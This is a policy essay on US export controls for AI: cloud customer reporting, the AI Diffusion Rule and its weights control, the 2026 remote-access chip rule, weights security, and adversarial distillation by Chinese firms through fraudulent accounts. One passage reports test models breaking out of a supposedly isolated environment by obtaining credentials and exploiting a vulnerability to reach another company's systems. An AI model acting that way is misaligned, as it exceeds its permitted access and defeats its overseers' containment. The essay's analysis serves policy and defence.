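In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* proposed requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Each report would have identified the customer and the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to report such customers to the American provider, which would have passed the information on to the government.

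Providers would have had 15 days to report, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024). One of its examples is a foreign company signing an agreement to train a model on an American provider's computers, so the duty could have arisen before training began. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Secretary of Commerce was to set the technical parameters later, including how large a model had to be, and that the definition might cover every sufficiently large model.

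The proposal would not have restricted what foreign customers could train, but a ban on large runs on rented chips would require the same information. Companies that commented on an earlier version raised problems that would also apply to a ban. Some told BIS that malicious customers would get around identity checks. Others expected foreign customers to move to cloud companies based in other countries if the government restricted accounts.

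The proposed rule had not been finalized as of March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that the requirement to report training runs was based on.

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and issued guidance applying existing end-use controls to AI training. Under the guidance, exporters may need a licence if they know that a data center will use their chips to train a model for a company from an arms-embargoed country, and that the model is meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. These controls depend on the model's intended use, whereas a training ban would depend on its size. The guidance could therefore cover a small model for designing a chemical weapon but not an enormous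 one for translating novels.

The AI Diffusion Rule contained the nearest thing to a training ban, in the conditions the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attached to chips. A company from one of the 18 partner countries could buy advanced chips without a licence, but first had to sign a certificate. The buyer promised not to rent the chips to any company based or headquartered outside the listed countries for training a model covered by 4E091, unless BIS agreed. Once the buyer's chips totalled 253 million TPP, the seller also had to send the certificate to BIS. That is about 16,000 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in six months.

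Suppose a Japanese company had bought the 50,000 chips on these terms. It could have used them to train a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, or rented them to a German company for the same purpose. It could not have rented them to the Brazilian company for that run without permission, even if the weights never left Japan. For the Brazilian company, this would have been a ban on training, at least on chips bought under the exception. This ban was narrower than the general proposal because the certificate used the definition in 4E091, which excluded published models and closed models no better than the best published model.

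Another licence exception let private companies receive advanced chips to develop, manufacture or store such products. BIS wrote in the preamble that nobody could use this exception if the chips' final use was training an AI model of any size. The regulation itself does not mention training, but it has much the same effect because it covers only development, production and storage. A server factory could have held thousands of H100s until it shipped them to customers, but it could not have trained its own model on them.

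Red flag 28, which warned cloud companies about customers who might export the weights, was milder. A provider could go ahead with the training once it had dealt with that concern.

BIS was thus willing to restrict training when it could tie the restriction to the supply of chips. It used that power to keep certain customers from certain models, and it did not limit how much companies from the partner countries could train for themselves.

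### The cost to harmless models

The main drawback of a ban is that it would also stop foreign companies from making large models that are harmless or do a great deal of good. Two models that take the same number of operations to train would face the same limit, even if one could help design a pathogen and the other could only forecast the weather. A company can comply with a weights rule by guarding the file well and moving it only where the rule allows, but no security measures would make a large run legal under a ban.

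In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS wrote that the world could not get the full benefit of advanced AI unless trusted organizations outside the United States could obtain large quantities of chips or the models themselves. Such organizations might find uses that American companies would miss. BIS mentioned faster drug development, better climate models and personal tutors for students as possible benefits.

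Supporters of a ban can reply that it would apply only to the largest runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a temporary halt above a threshold, and BIS's hardware proposal would also have allowed smaller models. BIS expected its frontier controls not to affect the vast majority of AI technology. A foreign hospital or university that needs a specialized model may never use close to 10^26 operations to train it, although a limit of 10^25 would affect more of these institutions.

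This answer is weaker for a company that wants to build a large general-purpose model for ordinary customers. The company could still pay to use an American model over the internet, but Washington could cut off the service. Supporters of a ban therefore have to argue that the danger is great enough to justify it. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that leading developers could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. Someone who believes that forecast will see a few years without new foreign models as a small sacrifice. Someone who worries mainly about theft will see less reason to make it, because better security could remove much of the risk and still let the company build its model.

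The government could allow exceptions to the ban. The certificate in the AI Diffusion Rule forbade certain training only "without prior authorization", and BIS could similarly approve a large run if the developer had a good purpose and a secure data center. But officials would then have to judge a model before anyone had trained it, and the case for a ban rests largely on the claim that nobody can do that reliably.

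## The case for limiting access to computing power instead

A limit on access to computing power restricts who may use large numbers of chips, whatever they compute and wherever the results go. To enforce it, officials need to know who is using the chips and how many. They do not have to judge a model before anyone has trained it, or track a file that someone can copy in hours. In November 2026 the United States extended its chip controls to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and the same rule ended its control on weights.

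### How the AI Diffusion Rule ended

The AI Diffusion Rule came out five days before President Trump took office. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes it as immediately controversial, and Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and US partners and allies. The allies had reason to object, since only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 listed partners. Poland and Portugal would have faced the same chip caps as Brazil.

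When the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it promised a replacement but did not settle its contents. For the next 18 months, ECCN 4E091, the entry for weights, stayed in the regulations unenforced. Morrison Foerster notes that companies were also unsure about other parts of the rule, because some of those parts only wrote down existing BIS guidance to exporters.

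The formal rescission took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented it as formalizing the decision of May 2025. BIS deleted 4E091, several licence exceptions and the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. As a result, the United States no longer has a general licence requirement for model weights. BIS kept the exception for companies that develop and manufacture chips and servers, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule.

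### What the remote-access rule requires

Under the earlier chip controls, a Chinese company and its subsidiary in Singapore each needed a licence to buy H100s, but neither needed one to rent the same chips from an independent data center in Malaysia. This was because BIS had concluded in January 2009, and repeated in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

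The new rule controls the chips that make rentals of computing power possible, rather than treating every rental as an export. Section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the sender knows they will go into a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. This applies wherever the data center is located.

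"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. If the Brazilian company in the earlier example wanted to rent 1,000 of its 50,000 H100s to Tencent, a Chinese internet company, it would need a licence, because those chips total about 15.8 million TPP. It would still need one to rent them to Tencent's subsidiary in Singapore, because the ultimate parent is Chinese. Using a reseller would not avoid the requirement either, because the rule also covers indirect access.

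The company could not avoid the threshold by putting 500 of the chips in São Paulo and 500 in Rio de Janeiro and running them as one system, because BIS adds together "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

If the company had no Chinese customers when it bought the chips but started supplying Tencent two years later, that change of use would be an in-country transfer, and the owner or operator of the data center would have to apply for the licence. The rule also overrides an allowance in the export regulations for foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled American content, so chips built into a foreign server are still controlled.

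BIS reviews applications case by case with no default answer, which is milder than the presumption of denial that applies when a Chinese company wants to buy the most capable chips itself. Data centers already serving such customers on a large scale have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

The rule generally applies regardless of what the chips compute, but it exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products a shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The same chips can run a recommender and later train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption needs some way of knowing which its customer is doing.

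A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS says these countries have a higher-than-normal risk of chips being diverted to someone the United States did not approve. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Brazilian company therefore needs a licence to get its 50,000 chips, but it can then train a model of any size for itself unless BIS attaches conditions to that licence.

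### What 12 million TPP can and cannot train

BIS wants to make it harder for companies from arms-embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips. But the rule is based on the capacity a customer can use, whether or not a training run takes place. The formula from the first section shows how much training each amount of capacity allows.

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s. Together, at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, these chips perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second. They would take about ten and a half years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights. The 50,000 H100s in the same rule's allocation for most countries would finish the same run in about 58 days.

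| Threshold | TPP | H100s | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule, 2026 | 12 million | 760 | 13 months | 10.6 years |
| Licence-free purchases by one buyer per year, 2025 rule | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 6 months | 4.7 years |
| Country allocation, 2025 rule | 790 million | 50,000 | 6 days | 58 days |

A company that stays just under 12 million TPP therefore cannot realistically complete a 10^26-operation run, but it could complete one of 10^25 operations in a little over a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 as a typical ceiling in proposals for a training ban. For Chinese companies that rent from a single data center, the rule works a bit like a ban at about that level, although BIS can license exceptions and no inspector has to monitor training runs.

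These times depend on the precision of the calculation. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer training at 8 bits could finish a 10^26-operation run on the same 760 chips in about five years. More efficient training methods shorten the time further. DeepSeek reportedly trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, which calculate roughly as fast as H100s. A job that takes 2,000 such chips two months would take 760 of them a little over five months, and the company renting them would need no licence.

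TPP measures speed, so the rule also doesn't account for how long a rental lasts. If a Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s for a week, it gets about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, and the data center needs a licence. If it rents 750 for a year, it gets almost eight times as many operations, and the data center doesn't need a licence. A limit on training operations would count the year-long rental as the larger of the two.

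The threshold covers a lot of computing unrelated to training, such as a Chinese bank using 1,000 H100s to run a customer-service chatbot. BIS intends at least some of this, since it writes that the rule covers computing power for "training or running" advanced models. But the threshold misses small models built for dangerous purposes, although the older controls on weapons-related uses might still apply. The rule also does not stop the Brazilian company from training a very large model on its own chips and then selling the weights to a Chinese buyer, a sale that 4E091 would have restricted if it covered the model.

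The 790 million TPP allocation had different flaws. It would have applied to a very large order from a country with no hostile intentions, yet it left room for several companies there to train models above the weights threshold. It capped the chips entering a country but did not itself control who rented them afterwards. The AI Diffusion Rule addressed that through other conditions, including a requirement that some buyers promise not to rent out chips for certain training runs.

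### Renting, building and smuggling

The evidence that Chinese companies train models on rented foreign chips is fairly good, and much of it comes from their reactions to the rule. Four days before BIS announced it, Reuters reported that some companies were contacting data centers abroad to reserve Nvidia chips before Washington could tighten its restrictions, and that smaller AI labs were considering approaching large providers in Southeast Asia (*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, AsiaOne, 2026). After the rule came out, Reuters called such rentals a crucial workaround for developers of the most advanced models (*Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, AsiaOne, 2026). Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months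 to more than a year.

Moonshot has a reason to exaggerate if it hopes for a licence or for help from Beijing. Still, a company that could easily have trained its models on Chinese chips would have little reason to pay for American ones abroad.

The Financial Times reported that the British company Nscale has leasing contracts worth about $3 billion with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). One contract would let Tencent use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. The GB300 is much faster than the H100, but even 6,000 H100s would total about 95 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold.

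Chinese companies have also been building in the region. Thailand approved a project this year in which ByteDance's TikTok will spend 842 billion baht, almost $25 billion, on servers and other digital infrastructure. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) quotes Chen Jingwei, a data center expert, who attributes the boom to demand from local online shopping and efforts to get around the American chip ban. Not every Chinese-owned server in Thailand should therefore be counted as part of a training cluster.

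Chinese companies usually do the heavy work of training AI models in foreign data centers and the lighter work of inference in China. Chinese data center workers told the business magazine *Caijing* that they call this, roughly, "train abroad, run at home". The magazine's article, carried by 华尔街见闻 as *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (on the rising risks of using Southeast Asian computing power), explains that this was mostly legal if the customer was not on a US blacklist, did not hide its identity and did not smuggle the chips home. It also reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, publicly accused Moonshot of training its models on a cluster of GB300s in Thailand and of copying abilities on a large scale from Anthropic's best model by training on its answers. China's Foreign Ministry replied that the country's progress in AI came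 from its own efforts and from openness to cooperation.

Smuggling is a different problem and was already illegal. Suspected smuggling was also behind the scandal that came just before the rule. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese customers, and US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies diverting chips illegally. In early November, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed. The New York Times reported that US authorities had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this, and Reuters could not confirm it.

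According to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026), the Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. Singapore has confirmed an investigation into possible false declarations about servers that passed through its territory to Malaysia.

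Other cases do not depend on Megaspeed. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two other people with conspiring to divert servers to China. The prosecutors say that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that a substantial portion went on to China. None of the defendants has been convicted. Reuters also found procurement records showing that a Chinese university with close ties to the military and a place on a US export blacklist bought Nvidia H200s in October 2026.

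The smuggling cases support the licence requirement for the five countries better than they support the limit on rentals. A distributor willing to lie about where its servers are going will probably lie about who is renting them too. The case for section 744.24 depends on the legal deals, because a company like Nscale, which signs contracts openly and needs more Nvidia chips next year, has a lot to lose by breaking the rule.

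Politics certainly affected the timing. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the announcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. That may explain some of the rule's minor flaws, though it does not make the rule a bad one.

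### Objections to the rule

Lawyers have concentrated on how to count computing power. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the way BIS adds up data centers among the main points companies should consider commenting on. An operator with several sites has to decide whether they work "as a unified whole", and the firm suggests that such operators consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. BIS's summary adds to the difficulty because it refers to supplying "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. This matters a great deal for a data center with ten Chinese customers that rent 100 H100s each, because BIS could count 100 chips for each customer or 1,000 for all of them together.

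The rule may need some vagueness to be hard to get around. If BIS counted only single buildings, a customer could rent 700 chips in each of 20 buildings and connect them. If BIS defined a link precisely, operators would know exactly what kind of connection to avoid. Training across distant sites is also difficult, so truly separate data centers are less useful to a customer that rents them. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and can still clarify the wording, but companies have to comply in the meantime. Johnson (2026) points out in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department imposed the rule without prior notice and comment.

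Most of the burden falls on data centers, which have to investigate who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. Many have little time to do it. In May 2026 BIS told genuine operators that already had advanced chips that they could keep using them until further notice, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Six months later, those with large Chinese customers had 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so operators may worry about past contracts as well as future ones.

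The effects have spread to companies that have broken no rule. An industry insider told Yicai that Nvidia had temporarily suspended server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. When one company with a data center in Malaysia and many Chinese clients asked to extend its loans, the lenders delayed the request while they made further checks. Defenders of the rule can answer that it exempts small customers and recommender systems, and that banks also check who owns their customers. That answer is fair for large operators but less reassuring for a small one whose main client is Chinese.

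Whether BIS can enforce the rule is harder to judge. The Megaspeed investigation began in 2024 and was still open when the rule came out. BIS will now have to review applications from data centers around the world and check that they are truthful. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are waiting to see how aggressively Washington enforces the rule before deciding how much spending to move away from Nvidia.

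BIS does have some help with enforcement. An operator knows how many chips it rents out and has a contract with the customer, so it can follow a capacity rule without looking at what the customer computes. Nvidia and the lenders became more cautious before BIS had punished anyone. The Commerce Department has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, which gives their governments a reason to do some of the checking. This help should work reasonably well against companies that want to keep doing business with American suppliers, but it will do much less about shell companies set up to hide a Chinese parent.

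American companies will lose sales. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, about $4.5 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027, one source told Reuters. It may now spend up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware with Chinese suppliers instead. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes, and the money will go to Huawei, Cambricon and the companies' own chip units. BIS would presumably accept the lost sales, since any effective restriction would reduce Nvidia's business in China. More seriously, the redirected money could pay for the development of better Chinese chips.

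### The case against all of these controls

The remote-access rule limits access to computing power, not weights or training as such. Some critics would drop the limits on computing power too. China's government is the most obvious opponent, and its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). But Americans with no sympathy for Beijing could also oppose these limits.

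The argument begins with the claim that the controls have not worked. Moonshot released Kimi K3 after nearly four years of controls, and *Caijing* describes it as close to the best American closed models in overall ability and ahead of some on certain tests. The controls may even have encouraged developers to get more out of each chip. And if Kratsios is right that Moonshot trained on answers from Anthropic's model, it needed neither that model's weights nor the computing power used to train it. Neither a weights rule nor a limit on rented chips would prevent this kind of training.

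Kratsios's other accusation, however, supports the opposite conclusion. If Moonshot trained its models on GB300s in Thailand, it used American chips through a gap that the new rule is meant to close. K3 would then be evidence that Chinese developers could get around the old controls, but it would be little evidence of what they can do without Nvidia.

Critics can also argue that controls make customers look for other suppliers. Governments in Southeast Asia have seen Washington publish one set of chip limits, abandon it, and impose another that took effect three days after the announcement. They might reasonably want some of their data centers to run on hardware Washington cannot cut off. Chen expects operators in the region to look for customers outside China or to try other chips, including Chinese ones, although he thinks those still need time to mature. BIS says the United States wants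 the world to adopt American technology, which every restriction makes a little harder.

A licence requirement also burdens people who pose no threat. Most of what companies do with 1,000 chips is harmless, and BIS accepts this in at least one case, since it exempts recommender systems. A critic would ask why a Chinese hospital chain that analyzes medical scans should need a licence when an online shop does not.

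The strength of this case depends largely on how quickly China can replace the chips it loses. At the moment it cannot fully replace them. Reuters's sources say Chinese factories cannot meet the demand, and total AI investment by China's cloud providers will probably slow. The new rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

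Such a delay is most valuable to people who expect the next two or three years to be unusually dangerous, as supporters of a training ban generally do. If releases come once a year instead of every six months, American developers and governments have more time to prepare. People who expect the competition to last decades have more reason to worry about Huawei, which will have Tencent's money and a protected market in which to improve its chips.

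## Can a rule on weights be enforced?

The Commerce Department never enforced ECCN 4E091, the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights. A similar rule would have to make lawful holders comply, prevent theft of the weights, and deal with rivals who get the same abilities without them. Licences should work fairly well on lawful holders, but thieves would not apply for them, and rivals who never use the weights would not need them.

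### Making lawful holders comply

BIS would have few companies to watch, because most cannot currently afford a training run of 10^26 operations. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the three leading American AI companies.

The leading companies also have a lot to lose by breaking export rules. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company could not quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. A company that obeys an export order this way is unlikely to smuggle model weights abroad.

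Foreign companies that depend on American chips have a different reason to comply. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have revoked a validated data center operator's status in one country or worldwide, and refused it further chips. A company that needs new chips every year or two would probably fear losing access to them more than a fine.

Detecting a breach would be much harder. At eight chips to a server, 50,000 H100s fill 6,250 servers, which somebody has to ship, insure and take through customs. A 5.6-terabyte weights file, the size of Kimi K3's, doesn't go through customs and takes about 75 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If the sender encrypts the file, the transfer looks much like any other large transfer between two data centers.

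BIS would therefore have relied mostly on what companies told it. Validated operators had to monitor their own compliance, report any failure, keep records for five years and let BIS audit their records and facilities. Twice a year they had to send BIS a count of their chips at each site, including any they had lost, damaged or resold. They did not have to send a similar count of models or copies of weights.

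The hardest case is a foreign developer whose model comes under US law only because it used American chips. Suppose the Brazilian company trains a large closed model at home and secretly copies the weights to Chile. To prove a violation, BIS would have to show four things:

- The model took at least 10^26 operations to train.
- The company trained it on chips subject to US law.
- No published model was as good.
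- A copy of the weights left Brazil.

Chip records would help with the second point. They would help less with the first, because 50,000 H100s could have done the run in 58 days or spent the whole year answering customers' questions. If the company sold access to the model, anyone could compare it with published ones. The copy in Chile would not appear in any report to BIS. BIS would probably learn of it only through a tip from an employee, a business partner or an intelligence agency, or through an audit that turned up the file.

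BIS would have had advance notice of some foreign models, though. A company that got its chips as a validated end user could not train a model covered by 4E091 outside the listed countries without BIS's permission. The Brazilian company would have had to ask BIS before starting its run if it had that status, or if it had bought its chips under an ordinary licence that included the same condition. BIS could therefore enforce the weights rule abroad most easily where it also restricted the training.

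### Keeping the file from thieves

RAND (2024) gives two main reasons why weights are easier to guard than a model's architecture. The weights file is so large that a defender has a fair chance of noticing or blocking its transfer, whereas an engineer can memorize the architecture. Many people and programs use the weights, but few need to read the whole file, so a developer can let them work through an interface that makes copying difficult.

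BIS based its security conditions for weights stored abroad on much the same ideas. The conditions, set out in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations, required guards, dedicated storage devices, limits on connections, staff vetting and a program against insider threats. Operators also had to give the weights the highest federal security category, plan against the seizure of chips, detect tampering with hardware and software, and log how people used their systems.

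A list of measures does not tell anyone which attackers it would stop. RAND's framework, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, starts from the attacker instead. It has five security levels, each meant to hold off a more capable group:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
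| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

BIS's conditions seem closest to level 3, where RAND puts interfaces that resist copying and where a program against insider threats also fits. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar scale to research know-how. Its upper two levels, which suggest what BIS's conditions lack, include isolated facilities shielded against stray electronic signals, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel. BIS excluded people who had worked for certain governments, but it did not require anything like a security clearance for everyone else.

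If that comparison is right, the conditions would have protected well against criminals and dishonest employees, but much less well against Chinese intelligence, the adversary BIS worried about most. BIS could have demanded more, but few commercial data centers could have met level 5 while serving customers over the internet.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which level the leading laboratories have reached. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write only that most "might already" take the lower-level measures for protecting know-how. They expect the top two levels to change how a company works, and think some of the measures may need government help.

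An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 is less reassuring. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company was testing several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody stole any weights, but OpenAI had misjudged how well its system was isolated. A developer that makes the same mistake about the servers holding its weights may not find out in time to prevent a theft.

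Attackers are also getting better. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, a political activist and a state espionage operator who each used AI to attack many victims, in campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. One group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. In another breach, bulk theft began within hours of first access. RAND's levels date from 2024, so a developer may now need a higher level to stop the same kind of group.

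The thefts on public record show that AI companies and their suppliers are vulnerable, although none of those that Toner listed for the Senate in April 2026 involved the weights of a leading model:

- In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology.
- In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking large amounts of confidential information in 2022 and 2023, much of it about Google's AI chips.
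- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

The Mercor theft suggests that file size is not a reliable barrier to stealing weights, since it involved four terabytes and Kimi K3's weights would fill only somewhat more, 5.6 terabytes.

RAND counts at least one permanent leak of a leading model's weights, and possibly a second, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both developers had first shared the weights with outsiders they approved, Meta with researchers and Mistral with an early customer. A licence requirement for transfers makes companies more careful about this kind of sharing. It would not stop a thief, and a state that secretly copied a model would have good reason to hide it.

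### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions or tasks, saves the answers, and adjusts the student's weights until it produces similar ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers set up, describes it as a cheap way to pass skills from a large model to a smaller one with little loss of performance. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Google makes its fast, inexpensive Gemini Flash models this way, according to Toner. The dispute is about competitors who distill a company's models without permission, usually through false accounts.

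In distillation, the student model ends up with its own weights and the teacher's weights never leave their servers, so a rule on weights has no transfer to license. Distillation relies on online access to American models, which BIS had deliberately left open. Under 4E091, a student might have become a controlled model if it had learned enough from a large closed teacher. Even then, the rule would have controlled what the developer did with the student's weights, not the copying.

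OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. It later accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect its models' outputs automatically and of getting around its access restrictions, Just Security reports. In February 2026, Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, Fortune (2026) reported.

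By September the numbers had grown again. These are the minimum counts that Anthropic attributes to five Chinese companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

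DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 exchanges in the February total, but made roughly 80 times as many in two weeks of July. Better detection may explain part of that increase. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 a day per account, which is one every 100 seconds. A busy team of programmers could produce the same traffic, so a company might hesitate to block such an account.

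Not all of the activity in these counts produced training data. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to tidy up answers it had already collected. Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, although US agencies have made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies that took billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

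### How much ability distillation transfers

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the student models learned, and sources disagree about how much that was. In April, Toner thought it unlikely that distillation was the only or even the main reason Chinese developers could follow American ones so quickly. She told the Senate that distillation can supply training data, but that it is only one part of making a model and cannot be used to steal an entire one. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development and said it had significantly shortened development times and lowered costs.

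The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1, which the agencies date to early 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, and they may also have intelligence that they cannot publish. Still, the list cannot explain the original R1, which did the most to change opinions about Chinese AI.

Kimi K3 is a better test. The agencies say Moonshot trained it partly on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, then one of Anthropic's best models. British and American government testers examined K3's hacking abilities in July 2026, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting real software flaws, K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. It never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the most capable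 closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability.

Distillation evidently did not turn K3 into a copy of its teacher, at least for hacking, whereas someone who stole Fable 5's weights would have had Fable 5 itself. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, similarly wrote in an April memo that distilled models do not match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But the tests cannot show how much Claude's answers improved K3.

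Broader measures have the same limitation. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, uses an index that combines more than 50 tests. On that index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rose to 9 by November. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and K3 scored 158. SCSP warns that the narrower gap is not proof of distillation, because Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own.

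Anthropic reports from its own experiments that distillation can bring "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and software tool use with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, though it gives no figure. It also found that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that the teacher's safeguards do not carry over. If so, a weights rule leaves a serious gap, because a developer could create the kind of model BIS feared without obtaining a controlled file. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patent applications and found that several institutions linked to the Chinese military had collected American models' outputs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026).

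Developers have the best defences against distillation. Anthropic looks for networks of false accounts, checks some users' identities, and shows only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training. Such measures can work. Zhipu gave up trying to learn hacking skills from Fable after the model's safeguards interfered, then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. Keeping a model off the market therefore protects well against distillation, but it gives up the wide foreign access that BIS wanted to preserve.

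### The leakage of know-how

A competitor can also learn how to train a better model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. They report that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

At that rate, two years of progress cuts the required computing to an eighth. A developer whose methods were two years out of date could therefore replace a run of 10^26 operations with one of 1.25 × 10^25 if it learned everything its rivals had discovered. The smaller run would fall below the threshold in 4E091 and take about 16 months on the roughly 760 H100s that a data center can rent to Chinese customers without a licence under the remote-access rule. Stolen know-how would thus help a developer get around limits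 on computing power as well as a rule on weights.

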